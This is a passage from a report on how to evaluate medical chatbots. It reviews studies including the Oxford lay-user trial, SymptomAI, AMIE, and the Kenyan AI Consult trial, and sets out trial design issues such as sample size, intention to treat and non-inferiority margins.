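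Participants received £2.25 each and may not have tried very hard. But people in the control group received the same payment and named more conditions. Low effort could explain the difference only if it hurts chatbot users more than web searchers. This is possible, since chatbot users have to type out their symptoms and a search takes only a few words, but people at home can also put little effort into describing their symptoms.

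The trial had only ten scenarios, a limitation that more participants would not have fixed. Every group saw the same ten, so the comparison between groups is reasonably fair, but the result may not hold for other cases, such as a child's fever or a drug side effect.

In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), Adam Mahdi, one of the trial's leaders, compared testing with diverse, real users to the clinical trials that new drugs need. The Oxford trial provides slightly weaker evidence than this comparison suggests. It randomised people as a drug trial does, but it measured what they understood and what they said they would do. The participants were not ill and did not actually seek care, so the trial is at level 3 of Fryback and Thornbury's scheme.

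### SymptomAI and people with real symptoms

In a much larger Google study, *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) invited Fitbit app users in the United States to discuss their own symptoms with a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people completed at least one conversation. Each conversation ended with a list of possible diagnoses.

The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions. In the basic version, which imitated an ordinary chatbot, the user led the conversation. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of five possible diagnoses, two with the standard questions that medical students learn and two with questions the model chose. To check the lists, the researchers asked participants what diagnosis a healthcare provider had given them, and counted a list as right if it included that diagnosis.

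On average, the four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate than the basic one. Those with standard questions were right 77.5% of the time and those with the model's own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence for asking questions first, because people were randomly assigned to versions that all used the same underlying model. The finding also fits the Oxford transcripts and the result for the symptom-assessment app. Kerstin Denecke, a medical informatics professor in Bern, also argued in heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* that a medical chatbot should take a structured history.

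Google's comparison with doctors is less convincing. Three experienced family physicians took turns reading the conversations and writing their own lists, and another physician then judged all the lists without knowing their source. The chatbot's lists were more accurate (odds ratio 2.56), but the physicians couldn't ask their own questions or examine anyone. The paper nonetheless concludes that the system's "end-to-end real-world performance is superior to board certified clinicians". *SymptomAI*, Google's July summary of the study (Breda and Sunshine, 2026), leaves out the claim of superiority and acknowledges that physicians might have gathered different information if they had led the interview.

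The accuracy figures also come from a small and selected part of the sample. Only 1,228 participants, or 9%, reported a usable diagnosis, and the physicians reviewed 517 of these. Some had received their diagnosis before they opened the app, so they may have described their symptoms in a doctor's terms. The researchers also used a language model to remove conversations with too little information for any medical assessment. This is reasonable for comparing diagnostic reasoning, but it excludes people who failed to explain their symptoms, and incomplete explanations caused much of the trouble in the Oxford trial.

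SymptomAI's accuracy of over 70% is for the list the chatbot produced. The closest Oxford equivalent is the 66% to 73% of conversations in which a model mentioned a relevant condition, which is fairly similar. The Oxford participants' 34.5% measures something different, so SymptomAI's higher figure doesn't show that the problem has gone away. Google did not report how many participants understood the list or chose the right level of care because of it, so the study has no counterpart to the Oxford trial's lowest figures.

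All five groups used a chatbot, so SymptomAI can't show whether people were better off than they would have been using web search or no tool. The study is large, includes real patients and is more realistic than any benchmark, but it is still mainly a level 2 study.

### The visit-preparation trial

Researchers did ask patients in a second Google study whether a chatbot had helped them. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. It asks about the visit, explains what is likely to happen and lists questions for the doctor. The control group used a chatbot built on the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with minimal instructions.

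In surveys after 460 conversations, 73.8% of people who had used the preparation chatbot felt ready for their visit, compared with 57.0% of the control group. They were also more likely to feel confident about what to ask (81.4% compared with 67.1%). Physicians who reviewed 272 completed conversations rated the preparation chatbot's help as more comprehensive.

The patients' and physicians' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated. A company that reports only user satisfaction therefore provides little evidence about the medical quality of its answers, and high ratings from physicians don't show that patients felt helped.

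Physicians rated safety as good at every step in 93.7% of conversations with the preparation chatbot and 96.4% of those in the control group. Tan and colleagues describe safety as similarly high in both. The difference is not statistically significant, but with only 83 control conversations, the preparation chatbot's true share could be up to about 8 percentage points lower. A developer who wants to claim that a chatbot is more helpful without being less safe would need a larger sample and would have to set the largest acceptable drop in safety in advance.

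Dropout is the trial's main weakness. The researchers randomised 5,960 people, but only 1,656 started, and 802 remained in the analysis after the researchers removed empty chats, chats unrelated to health and ineligible users. Medical trials normally use intention to treat, which means analysing everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they used the product. Leaving out 87% of people can undo the balance that randomisation creates. This may have happened here, since 35.2% of the remaining conversations with the preparation chatbot were about specialist appointments, compared with 22.7% in the control group. The main results for feeling prepared and knowing what to ask held up after statistical adjustment for such differences, but adjustment can only correct for recorded differences.

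The trial collected almost no data on what happened at the appointments. Two weeks later, only 59 of the people who answered a follow-up survey had seen a doctor. Of these, 71.7% in the preparation group and 69.2% in the control group had raised the topics they prepared. Every participant used a chatbot, as in SymptomAI, so preparing with pen and paper might have worked as well.

### AMIE with a doctor watching

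AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google research system that interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. Its developers first tested it on trained actors who played patients, as in medical students' practical exams. AMIE matched primary care doctors in these consultations and beat them in some respects. Actors can answer follow-up questions, unlike written vignettes, but they are not ill and have studied the case. The doctors in these studies also had to work by text chat, which is not how they normally see patients.

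Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, then tried AMIE on real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every chat live over a video call and could stop it if there was a risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else, if the chat caused serious distress, if there was potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked. After the chat, the physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The doctor at the appointment received the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

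The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats. Eight weeks after the appointments, physicians who had not seen AMIE's output worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses had included the final diagnosis, or something very close, in 88 of 98 cases (90%; two patients had missed their appointments). Its first choice was right in 56% of cases.

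The study left out many of the patients for whom a chatbot would be most dangerous. Clinic staff had already screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people whose main complaint was about mental health. Patients also had to speak English, have a single main complaint and already belong to the practice. They had to own a computer because the supervision system didn't work on phones. People over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits in that period, but most participants were younger.

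No participant was sent to emergency care, so the study provides no evidence on whether AMIE recognises an emergency, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge. The study also shows that it is hard to keep out excluded patients. Two of the 114 people who began a chat turned out to want help with a pregnancy or a mental health problem, although they had booked their appointments for something else. The same is likely to happen with a public chatbot that relies on users to say what their problem is.

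The study also had no control group. Patients were satisfied and their attitudes to AI improved, but they might have been just as pleased with a long chat with a nurse. They also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they behaved. Physicians rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans against those of the patients' own doctors. They found no significant difference in overall quality or safety, and preferred the doctors' plans for practicality and cost. However, the patients' doctors had AMIE's transcript and list before the appointment, and at least some read them. This may also have raised the 90% figure, because in 52 of the 98 cases the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, and a doctor who had just read AMIE's list may have been more likely to choose a diagnosis from it.

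Real patients rated AMIE's conversations lower than actors playing patients had in earlier studies, especially on trust. Fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. Testing with actors is useful preparation for testing with patients, but actors' ratings are likely to be too generous.

### What no stops in 100 chats can show

Supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, which by the rule of three is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The clinic had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, so at a 3% rate supervisors would have had to stop about 43 chats if every patient had used AMIE. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats, so each version was tested in only 50 chats, and no stops in 50 chats is compatible with a rate of up to about 6%.

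On three occasions, supervisors also spoke to the patient about something in the chat that did not meet the criteria for a stop. One checked for a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care, which is advice a patient at home would need too. A third corrected AMIE's mistake of treating a past operation as still to come. If we count all three as interventions, the true intervention rate could be as high as 7.6%.

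The study shows that AMIE with a physician watching was safe enough to test on more patients. It doesn't show that AMIE would be safe alone, and having a physician watch every chat is too expensive for routine use. Brodeur and colleagues describe a lighter arrangement at Alan Health, where a physician rates each reply from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes. That would catch an error in advice about a rash in time, but a patient with chest pain might act on bad advice before the physician saw it. A developer who wants to loosen supervision should do it in steps, and count at each step how many errors the supervisors find and how many they find too late.

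### Shadow deployment

Part of the AMIE study was a shadow deployment, like the hidden test of Epic's second sepsis model. AMIE wrote a treatment plan for each patient, but the researchers showed it to neither the patient nor the doctor. They later put AMIE's plan and the doctor's own plan into the same format, and physicians compared the two. The physicians correctly identified the source in only 59% of cases.

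The main advantage of shadow deployment is that it tests the system on the real mix of patients, including the vague and the unusual, without letting its mistakes hurt them. But a hidden chatbot can't ask patients anything, so it has to work from a conversation that somebody else led, such as a call to a nurse line. If the nurse asked all the right questions, the chatbot gets a better description than it would have obtained alone. A sepsis alarm doesn't have this problem, because it reads the same hospital record whether or not anyone sees its score.

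The AMIE approach avoids part of this problem. The chatbot interviews the patient openly but writes its advice to a file, and a clinician decides what to tell the patient. Researchers can assess both the chatbot's questions and its advice. They can't learn whether patients would have understood or followed the advice, so shadow deployment can't replace a test with lay users.

Researchers also need to decide what to do if the hidden advice looks right and the clinician's looks wrong. If the model recommends an ambulance and the nurse has recommended rest, it would be hard to justify leaving the model's advice unread for eight weeks. But if someone checks it and calls the patient back, the advice is no longer fully hidden. The sensible compromise is to have an independent clinician review the most serious disagreements quickly, and to report every case in which that clinician intervened.

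### Checklist for a test with lay users

- Recruit the people named in the claim, including older people, those with little education and those who will use a phone.
- Use several dozen cases instead of ten, with both emergencies that seem minor and minor complaints that seem alarming. Have doctors fix the right answers before the test.
- Stop participants from pasting the case into the chat, for example by presenting it as a short video.
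- Randomly assign participants to the chatbot or to what they would otherwise use, and record what the comparison group saw.
- Test the product that patients will get, and record its version.
- Score the participant's final decision as well as the chatbot's reply, and report under-triage and over-triage separately.
- Read a random sample of transcripts. For each failure, note whether the participant left out a fact, the chatbot failed to ask for it, the chatbot gave bad advice, or the participant didn't follow good advice.
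- Choose the sample size from the smallest difference that matters. Detecting a rise from 43% to 48% in correct decisions takes about 1,550 participants per group, if each judges one case.
- Publish the plan in advance, and account for everyone assigned to a group, including those who gave up.

### Checklist for shadow deployment

- Include every eligible case in order, and report how many the system could not handle.
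- Hide the output from patients and the clinicians treating them, and check that it stayed hidden.
- Store the advice with the time and the model version before anyone knows the outcome.
- Name an independent clinician to review, on the same day, any case in which the model advised much more urgent care than the patient received.
- Follow patients for long enough to learn what was wrong with them, including through records from other hospitals. The people who settle the final diagnosis should not see the model's output.
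- Give the number of true emergencies next to the number missed, since 1,000 cases with five emergencies say little about emergencies.
- Set the error rate that would stop the project before looking at any results.

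## Randomised trials with patient outcomes

A randomised trial is the most reliable way to find out whether a chatbot's advice makes patients healthier. Shadow deployment can show that the advice was right, but not that it would have improved patients' health. In a trial, researchers randomly assign patients to the chatbot or a comparator, then track the health of both groups. With enough patients, the groups should be otherwise alike, so a difference in their health is probably due to the chatbot.

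Few trials of language models have measured patients' health. A large trial in Kenya did, but it tested a tool that clinicians used and patients never saw. In the Chinese hospital experiment, patients used the chatbot themselves, but nobody measured whether they recovered. Trials of therapy chatbots have measured their users' health. However, these trials tested treatment for conditions such as depression, which is a different task from telling someone whether a new symptom is urgent.

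### Penda Health's study of clinical errors

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of medical training instead of a doctor's degree, see most patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. A green light means the tool has found no problem. A yellow light marks a moderate concern that the officer can choose to read, and a red light opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

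*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

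The study's figures suggest why fewer errors did not clearly lead to better health. The tool prevented a treatment error in about 7% of visits. If that was a 13% reduction, the reviewers must have found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool. Yet only about 4% of patients said they weren't feeling better, so most of these errors can't have made much difference to how patients felt soon afterwards. This may be because many common illnesses get better whatever the clinician does.

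The reductions in errors are also somewhat uncertain. Employees of Penda and OpenAI carried out the study, and Penda was still changing the tool during the first part of it. The reviewers judged visits from the clinicians' notes, which the tool was partly meant to make fuller. When GPT-4.1 reviewed the visits, the reduction in treatment errors was 22% instead of 13%, which is another reason to be careful about using language models as judges.

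### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of AI Consult at Penda's clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer who learned something from the tool could also apply it to patients assigned to care without it.

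The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned each patient on days 3 and 14. Two experienced family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

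Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the result is also consistent with the tool having no effect.

The tool clearly improved the notes. A panel of physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* treats this as evidence of better decisions. The decisions may have been better, but officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so a better plan in the notes doesn't guarantee better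 treatment.

The tool did not clearly improve the treatment that officers gave. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the tool group and 46% in the control group received correct antibiotic treatment, which includes getting no antibiotic when they didn't need one. Treatment of high blood pressure and child malnutrition did not differ significantly either. Few patients had any one of these conditions (315 had a fever), so the trial could have missed a real improvement.

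Officers often did not follow good advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases. The trial therefore measured the tool's effect when users often ignored it, as they probably would in a clinic that bought such a tool.

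Only clinicians saw AI Consult, so the trial is weak evidence about advice to patients. They had examined the patient and could reject the 4% of alerts that were unsafe, whereas a patient at home would have much less information for judging the advice. The patients had already decided to visit a clinic, and the researchers excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment. The trial therefore can't show how a chatbot affects the decision to seek care.

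### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The most likely cause is that the two groups had a different mix of clinics. The busy Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of patients in the tool group but only 9% in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% in the tool group and 13% in the control group.

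This can reverse a result. In an invented example, Clinic A has sicker patients than Clinic B, and the tool cuts failures by a fifth at both.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) | 84 of 3,500 (2.4%) |
| Clinic B | 35 of 3,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 5,000 (1.6%) | 96 of 5,000 (1.9%) |

The tool seems harmful in the bottom row only because most of its patients came from Clinic A. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the problem. The trial's statistical model did roughly this, and it also allowed for differences between officers, so that a few officers with unusually many failures could not dominate the result. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. (These are not 14 separate confirmations, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.)

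The adjusted result is therefore a better guide than the raw one, and it was also the main analysis. But it doesn't prove that the tool helped patients, because its confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of treatment failure to an 8% increase. The raw result showed slightly more failures with the tool. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* described a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but the 23% is an estimate of what would have happened if the groups had been comparable.

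The tool may still have helped. The best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Using the language model cost about 4 cents per patient. If the best estimate is right, many clinics would consider that good value, at about $8 per failure prevented, not counting staff time and the software around the model.

The trial was too small to settle the matter because the researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The control group's failure rate was 2.0%, exactly what they had assumed, although they write that failures were rarer than expected. They were wrong to assume that a tool for checking notes could halve that rate.

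### The Chinese hospital experiment

In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, offering patients a chatbot reduced the chance of a prescription by 4.6 percentage points and raised the chance of a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, although patients used it before only 17% of visits. The experiment ran in June and early July 2025 at a public hospital in Sichuan. Patients received a link to the chatbot when they booked an appointment, about a day ahead on average. Most users sent a single message, and there were 1,192 exchanges before 956 visits.

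The researchers randomly chose 117 of the 179 doctors who saw outpatients during the experiment, then offered the chatbot to a random half of those doctors' patients. None of the other 62 doctors' patients had access. If seeing patients who had used the chatbot had changed the 117 doctors' habits, their patients who were not offered it would have received different care from the 62 doctors' patients. Chen and colleagues found no such difference, so the effects seem to have come from what patients brought to the appointment. Doctors' habits could still change if most of their patients arrived with a chatbot's advice. In this trial, fewer than one in ten did.

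In surveys, 84.5% of patients with access to the chatbot said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of those without. The share who were very satisfied was also lower with access, at 83.3% compared with about 86%, though this difference could be due to chance. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the response rate was lower among those offered the chatbot, so neither result is very reliable. Hospital records show that patients in both groups bought their prescribed drugs and completed their tests at similar rates. Chatbot users may have become more sceptical of the doctor's advice but still followed it about as often.

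Some of the effect on testing may have lasted. Between October and December, patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to have a test when they visited, though this result was only marginally significant. The effect on prescriptions had disappeared by then.

Nobody knows whether the chatbot made these patients healthier. Even the small fall in return visits within two weeks was no longer significant when the researchers counted only each patient's first visit. A phone call on day 14, as in Kenya, would have shown whether patients who left without a prescription were still ill. The Kenyan researchers reached nearly all of their 9,691 patients, so a similar follow-up might have been possible. However, the 17% take-up would have made any effect on health very hard to detect.

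### Therapy chatbots

Therapy is one area where researchers have randomly assigned patients to a language model and measured their symptoms. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use a chatbot called Therabot or join a waiting list. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and that their eating-disorder concerns fell by 19%.

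These percentages measure how much users improved from the start of the trial, so they overstate the chatbot's effect. People often sign up for a study when they feel particularly bad, and many would have improved anyway. Therabot's effect is the difference between its users' improvement and that of the people on the waiting list. Even this difference may be too large, because people on a waiting list know they are not getting the chatbot and may put off looking for other help.

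A trial with a tougher comparator found no overall effect on symptoms. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, randomised 540 US adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to an app called Limbic Care or a digital workbook. Both taught the same exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Over six weeks, people opened the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it. Anxiety and depression improved by about the same amount in both groups.

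The researchers, several of whom worked for the app's maker, had expected it to reduce symptoms more than the workbook. If they had measured only engagement, they would have reported a clear success. Anxiety fell more among people who chose the app's guided sessions. But those people may have been more motivated or already improving, so the finding justifies another trial but is not evidence that the sessions work.

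Adverse events were similar in the two groups of the Limbic Care trial, but the trial excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm. It therefore doesn't show that the app is safe for the people a bad answer could hurt most. According to Dartmouth, the Therabot researchers warn that such chatbots can become dangerous to people in a mental health crisis if no clinician oversees them.

Therabot and Limbic Care are different products, so the comparator may not fully explain their different results. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026), a wider review, combined trials of AI chatbots that deliver CBT, a broader category than language models. Ten studies showed a moderate improvement in depression, of 0.40 standard deviations, but their results varied widely. Eight studies showed almost no effect on anxiety.

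Patients can now get free support from a general chatbot, so makers of specialised ones should show that theirs do better. In the pilot trial *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomised 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or a control group that only filled in assessments.

A randomised trial can also measure something other than health. In March 2026, Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* announced a randomised, double-blind study in which its system received better ratings for therapy quality than human clinicians did. Quality ratings are a surrogate measure, and the workbook trial shows that a product can do better than its comparator on a surrogate without reducing symptoms more.

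### Google's trial with Included Health

The next important evidence may come from Google's trial with Included Health, a US company that provides care online. *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced the trial on 3 February, when it was still awaiting ethics approval. The trial will compare conversational AI with standard practice among patients across the US who agree to take part. It would provide the control group that the AMIE study in Boston lacked.

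*Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026) says the trial was under way by 11 August, but Google had not reported any results. Neither announcement specifies the main outcome. If it is the quality of the conversation or the accuracy of the diagnosis, the trial could succeed without showing whether patients were healthier.

### Choosing outcomes and counting harms

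A trial's main outcome should matter to patients and happen often enough to measure. Deaths and hospital admissions matter most but are rare in primary care, where persistent symptoms are more common. The Kenyan trial combined these and other events into one outcome, which gave it more events to count. But with a combined outcome, ten fewer lingering colds and one more death would look like an improvement, so researchers should also report each part separately.

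The length of follow-up also determines which benefits a trial can detect. NPR describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. AI Consult prompted the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an unusual sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have missed it without the prompt. If she had missed it, the boy's cold would probably still have cleared up within 14 days, and he might have counted as a treatment success.

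Trials of advice given directly to patients need a different definition of treatment failure from the one in the Kenya trial, which included unplanned emergency visits. A triage chatbot should send someone having a heart attack to the emergency department. A better measure of failure would be serious illness or death that earlier care could probably have prevented, with unnecessary emergency visits counted separately. Physicians who don't know which patients used the chatbot should decide which cases meet each definition.

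Trials need to plan how they will measure harms as carefully as they plan how to measure benefits. In the Kenyan trial, an independent safety board reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping. There were 33 serious events (27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths), and reviewers linked none of them to the tool. By the rule of three, finding no tool-related events among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 in 10,000. Reviewers may also find it hard to recognise a harm caused by something the tool failed to mention. Comparing all serious events between the groups avoids having to judge whether the tool caused each one, but it takes far more patients.

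Researchers also have to find out what happened to people who stop responding. In the Kenyan trial, researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the tool group and 29 in the control group. This is a small share of the total, but the trial had only 196 failures, so a few unrecorded ones could shift the result. Phone calls and app notifications are most likely to miss people who are in hospital or have died, so a chatbot trial should get participants' permission at the start to check hospital and death records.

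### Intention to treat

Intention-to-treat analysis is especially important when many people ignore the chatbot they are offered. In the Chinese experiment, people who used the chatbot were more often young, male and employed than those who ignored it. Younger people with jobs tend to be healthier, so comparing only the users with the whole control group could make a useless chatbot look effective.

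An intention-to-treat analysis shows the effect of offering the chatbot. To estimate its effect on those who used it, researchers can divide the overall effect by the difference in use between the groups. In China, 4.6 points divided by 0.171 gives a 27-point reduction in prescriptions among users. This keeps the benefit of randomisation, but it assumes that the offer had no effect on people who didn't use the chatbot. The hospital's message encouraging patients to try it may have led some to ask a different chatbot. If so, 27 points is too high. It also seems large for what was usually a single exchange.

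Agweyu and colleagues call their main analysis intention to treat, but they left out some patients after randomisation. These included 306 who saw officers from both groups and 254 who saw more than one officer in the same group. Patients who saw officers from both groups are hard to assign to one. However, officers may have been more likely to ask a colleague for help with difficult cases, so these exclusions could have removed some of the patients for whom the tool mattered most. It would have been safer to count each patient in the group of the first officer they saw.

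### How many people a trial needs

The size of a trial depends mainly on how common the outcome is and how much the chatbot might change it. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is roughly:

people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share of people with a bad outcome in the control group, and p₂ is the share in the chatbot group. Suppose a chatbot could reduce treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.6%. This is a reduction of one fifth, which would be a good result for advice alone:

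7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0157) ÷ 0.004² ≈ 17,300 people per group

This assumes that researchers randomise each patient separately. If they randomise clinicians, as in Kenya, each additional patient adds less information because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The number of patients needed is then multiplied by a factor, calculated with the same formula used to reduce the 64 ChatGPT Health responses to about six independent cases. With 90 patients per clinician and an intraclass correlation of 0.01, the factor is 1 + 89 × 0.01 = 1.89, so each group needs about 32,800 patients and 364 clinicians. The Kenyan trial had about 4,700 patients and 52 clinicians in each group.

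Adding more patients per clinician helps little. At this correlation, 90 patients of one clinician provide as much information as 48 independent patients, and 900 provide as much as 90 independent patients. Researchers who need a larger trial should recruit more clinicians. For a patient-facing chatbot, they can usually avoid most of the problem by randomising individual patients, as Chen and colleagues did.

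Low take-up has a much larger effect on the number of people needed. If only 17% of people offered the chatbot use it, a reduction of 0.4 points among users becomes less than 0.07 points across the group. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so it grows by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.17², or about 35. The table applies this factor to the trial of 17,300 people per group, with each patient randomised separately.

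| Share offered the chatbot who use it | Factor | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 17,300 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 27,000 |
| 50% | 4 | 69,000 |
| 17% | 35 | 600,000 |

A trial also needs more people if the control group uses chatbots. Many people already have one on their phone, and researchers can't stop them asking it about their health. If 60% of the chatbot group and 30% of the control group use one, the 30-point difference means the trial needs 11 times as many people as it would if everyone in the chatbot group and no one in the control group did. Chen and colleagues partly avoided this problem because their patients, 44% of whom were farmers, had little previous experience with AI.

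A trial with 600,000 people in each group is rarely practical, but researchers can often use a smaller one. The most useful change is to randomise people when they open the app and ask a health question, instead of when they receive an invitation, because nearly everyone in the chatbot group would then use the chatbot. The control group could see ordinary search results or the number of a nurse line, depending on what the developer's claim compares the chatbot with.

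Researchers can also choose patients who are more likely to have bad outcomes. If 20% of the control group were likely to have one, a trial would need only about 1,450 people per group to detect the same one-fifth reduction, to 16%. Patients who recently left hospital with heart failure might have this level of risk. The result would not apply to healthy 30-year-olds with sore throats, but it would be a good test of a claim about heart failure.

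Even with these improvements, very rare outcomes would be hard to study. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths in primary care. Bilal Mateen, a senior researcher on their trial, told NPR the number was about 139,000. A trial that size would be expensive for a clinic network. A company with hundreds of millions of weekly users could recruit that many people quickly, but getting their consent and reliable records of their health would be much harder.

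### Non-inferiority and safety

A developer who claims that a chatbot is as safe as web search needs a non-inferiority trial, with the largest acceptable increase in harm fixed in advance. Finding no significant difference is not enough, as the Kenyan trial shows. In that trial, 14 patients in the tool group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, but its confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the odds of these events could have been almost twice as high with the tool.

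Agweyu and colleagues state in their abstract that the tool "was safe". Later they write that the lack of a difference is not evidence of equivalent safety, and that they had not set a non-inferiority margin. The second statement describes their evidence better.

Low take-up is particularly dangerous in a non-inferiority trial. People who ignore the chatbot make the groups look more alike, which makes a benefit harder to detect but makes it easier for the developer to show that the chatbot is no worse. Suppose that using a chatbot makes people with emergencies 20 percentage points more likely to delay care. If only 17% of the people offered the chatbot use it, the overall increase is 3.4 points, and researchers running a large enough trial could declare it non-inferior with a margin of 5 points. Researchers should therefore set a minimum level of use before the trial starts. They should also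 estimate the effect on users and check that it falls within the margin.

The margin should depend on how bad the outcome is. It may be acceptable for 5 more people in every 100 to book an unnecessary appointment if the chatbot has other benefits, but few patients would accept the same increase in missed heart attacks, however convenient the chatbot was.

### Blinding

Participants know whether they were given a chatbot or, say, a workbook, and any hope or disappointment they feel about it can affect how they report their symptoms. This matters in the therapy trials, where the main outcomes are questionnaires that participants fill in themselves. Researchers can give the control group a different chatbot and not say which one they are testing, but the trial then shows only whether one chatbot is better than the other.

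When researchers can't blind participants, they can still blind the people who collect and judge the outcomes. In the Kenyan trial, neither the assistants who made the phone calls nor the physicians who judged treatment failures knew which group a patient was in. Patients didn't know either, because only the officer saw the screen. Participants' beliefs also have less effect on outcomes such as hospital admission, though a chatbot can still affect who goes to hospital and therefore who is admitted.

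### Model updates and reporting

A trial can take a year, and the model it tests may be out of date before the trial ends. Agweyu and colleagues used one version of GPT-4o throughout, so it is clear which system their result applies to. Much more capable models were available by the time they published it. They recommend treating the result as a benchmark for its time instead of a fixed estimate of what such tools can do. A newer model might give better advice, but patients would not necessarily do better, because officers could still ignore the advice.

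Researchers can update the model during a trial if they plan for it. They should keep randomising patients to the chatbot and control groups after the update, so that each version has a control group from the same period. If they compared chatbot users after the update with a control group from before it, they couldn't separate the effect of the new model from the effects of other changes, such as the start of the flu season. The main result would be an average across the versions, and each version alone would probably have too few patients for a firm conclusion. The protocol should also allow urgent safety fixes at any time and require the researchers to record when they make them.

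Readers can judge a trial only if they know what the researchers tested. Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the standard guidelines for reporting randomised trials, researchers should report which version of the AI system they used, how they handled poor or missing input, and how the system's output affected decisions. They should also analyse its errors. Agweyu and colleagues say they followed CONSORT-AI. They published the full instructions they gave the model, and reported how often officers followed its red alerts and how many of those alerts were unsafe. They also disclosed that a configuration error gave some officers in the control group access to the tool, affecting 45 visits.

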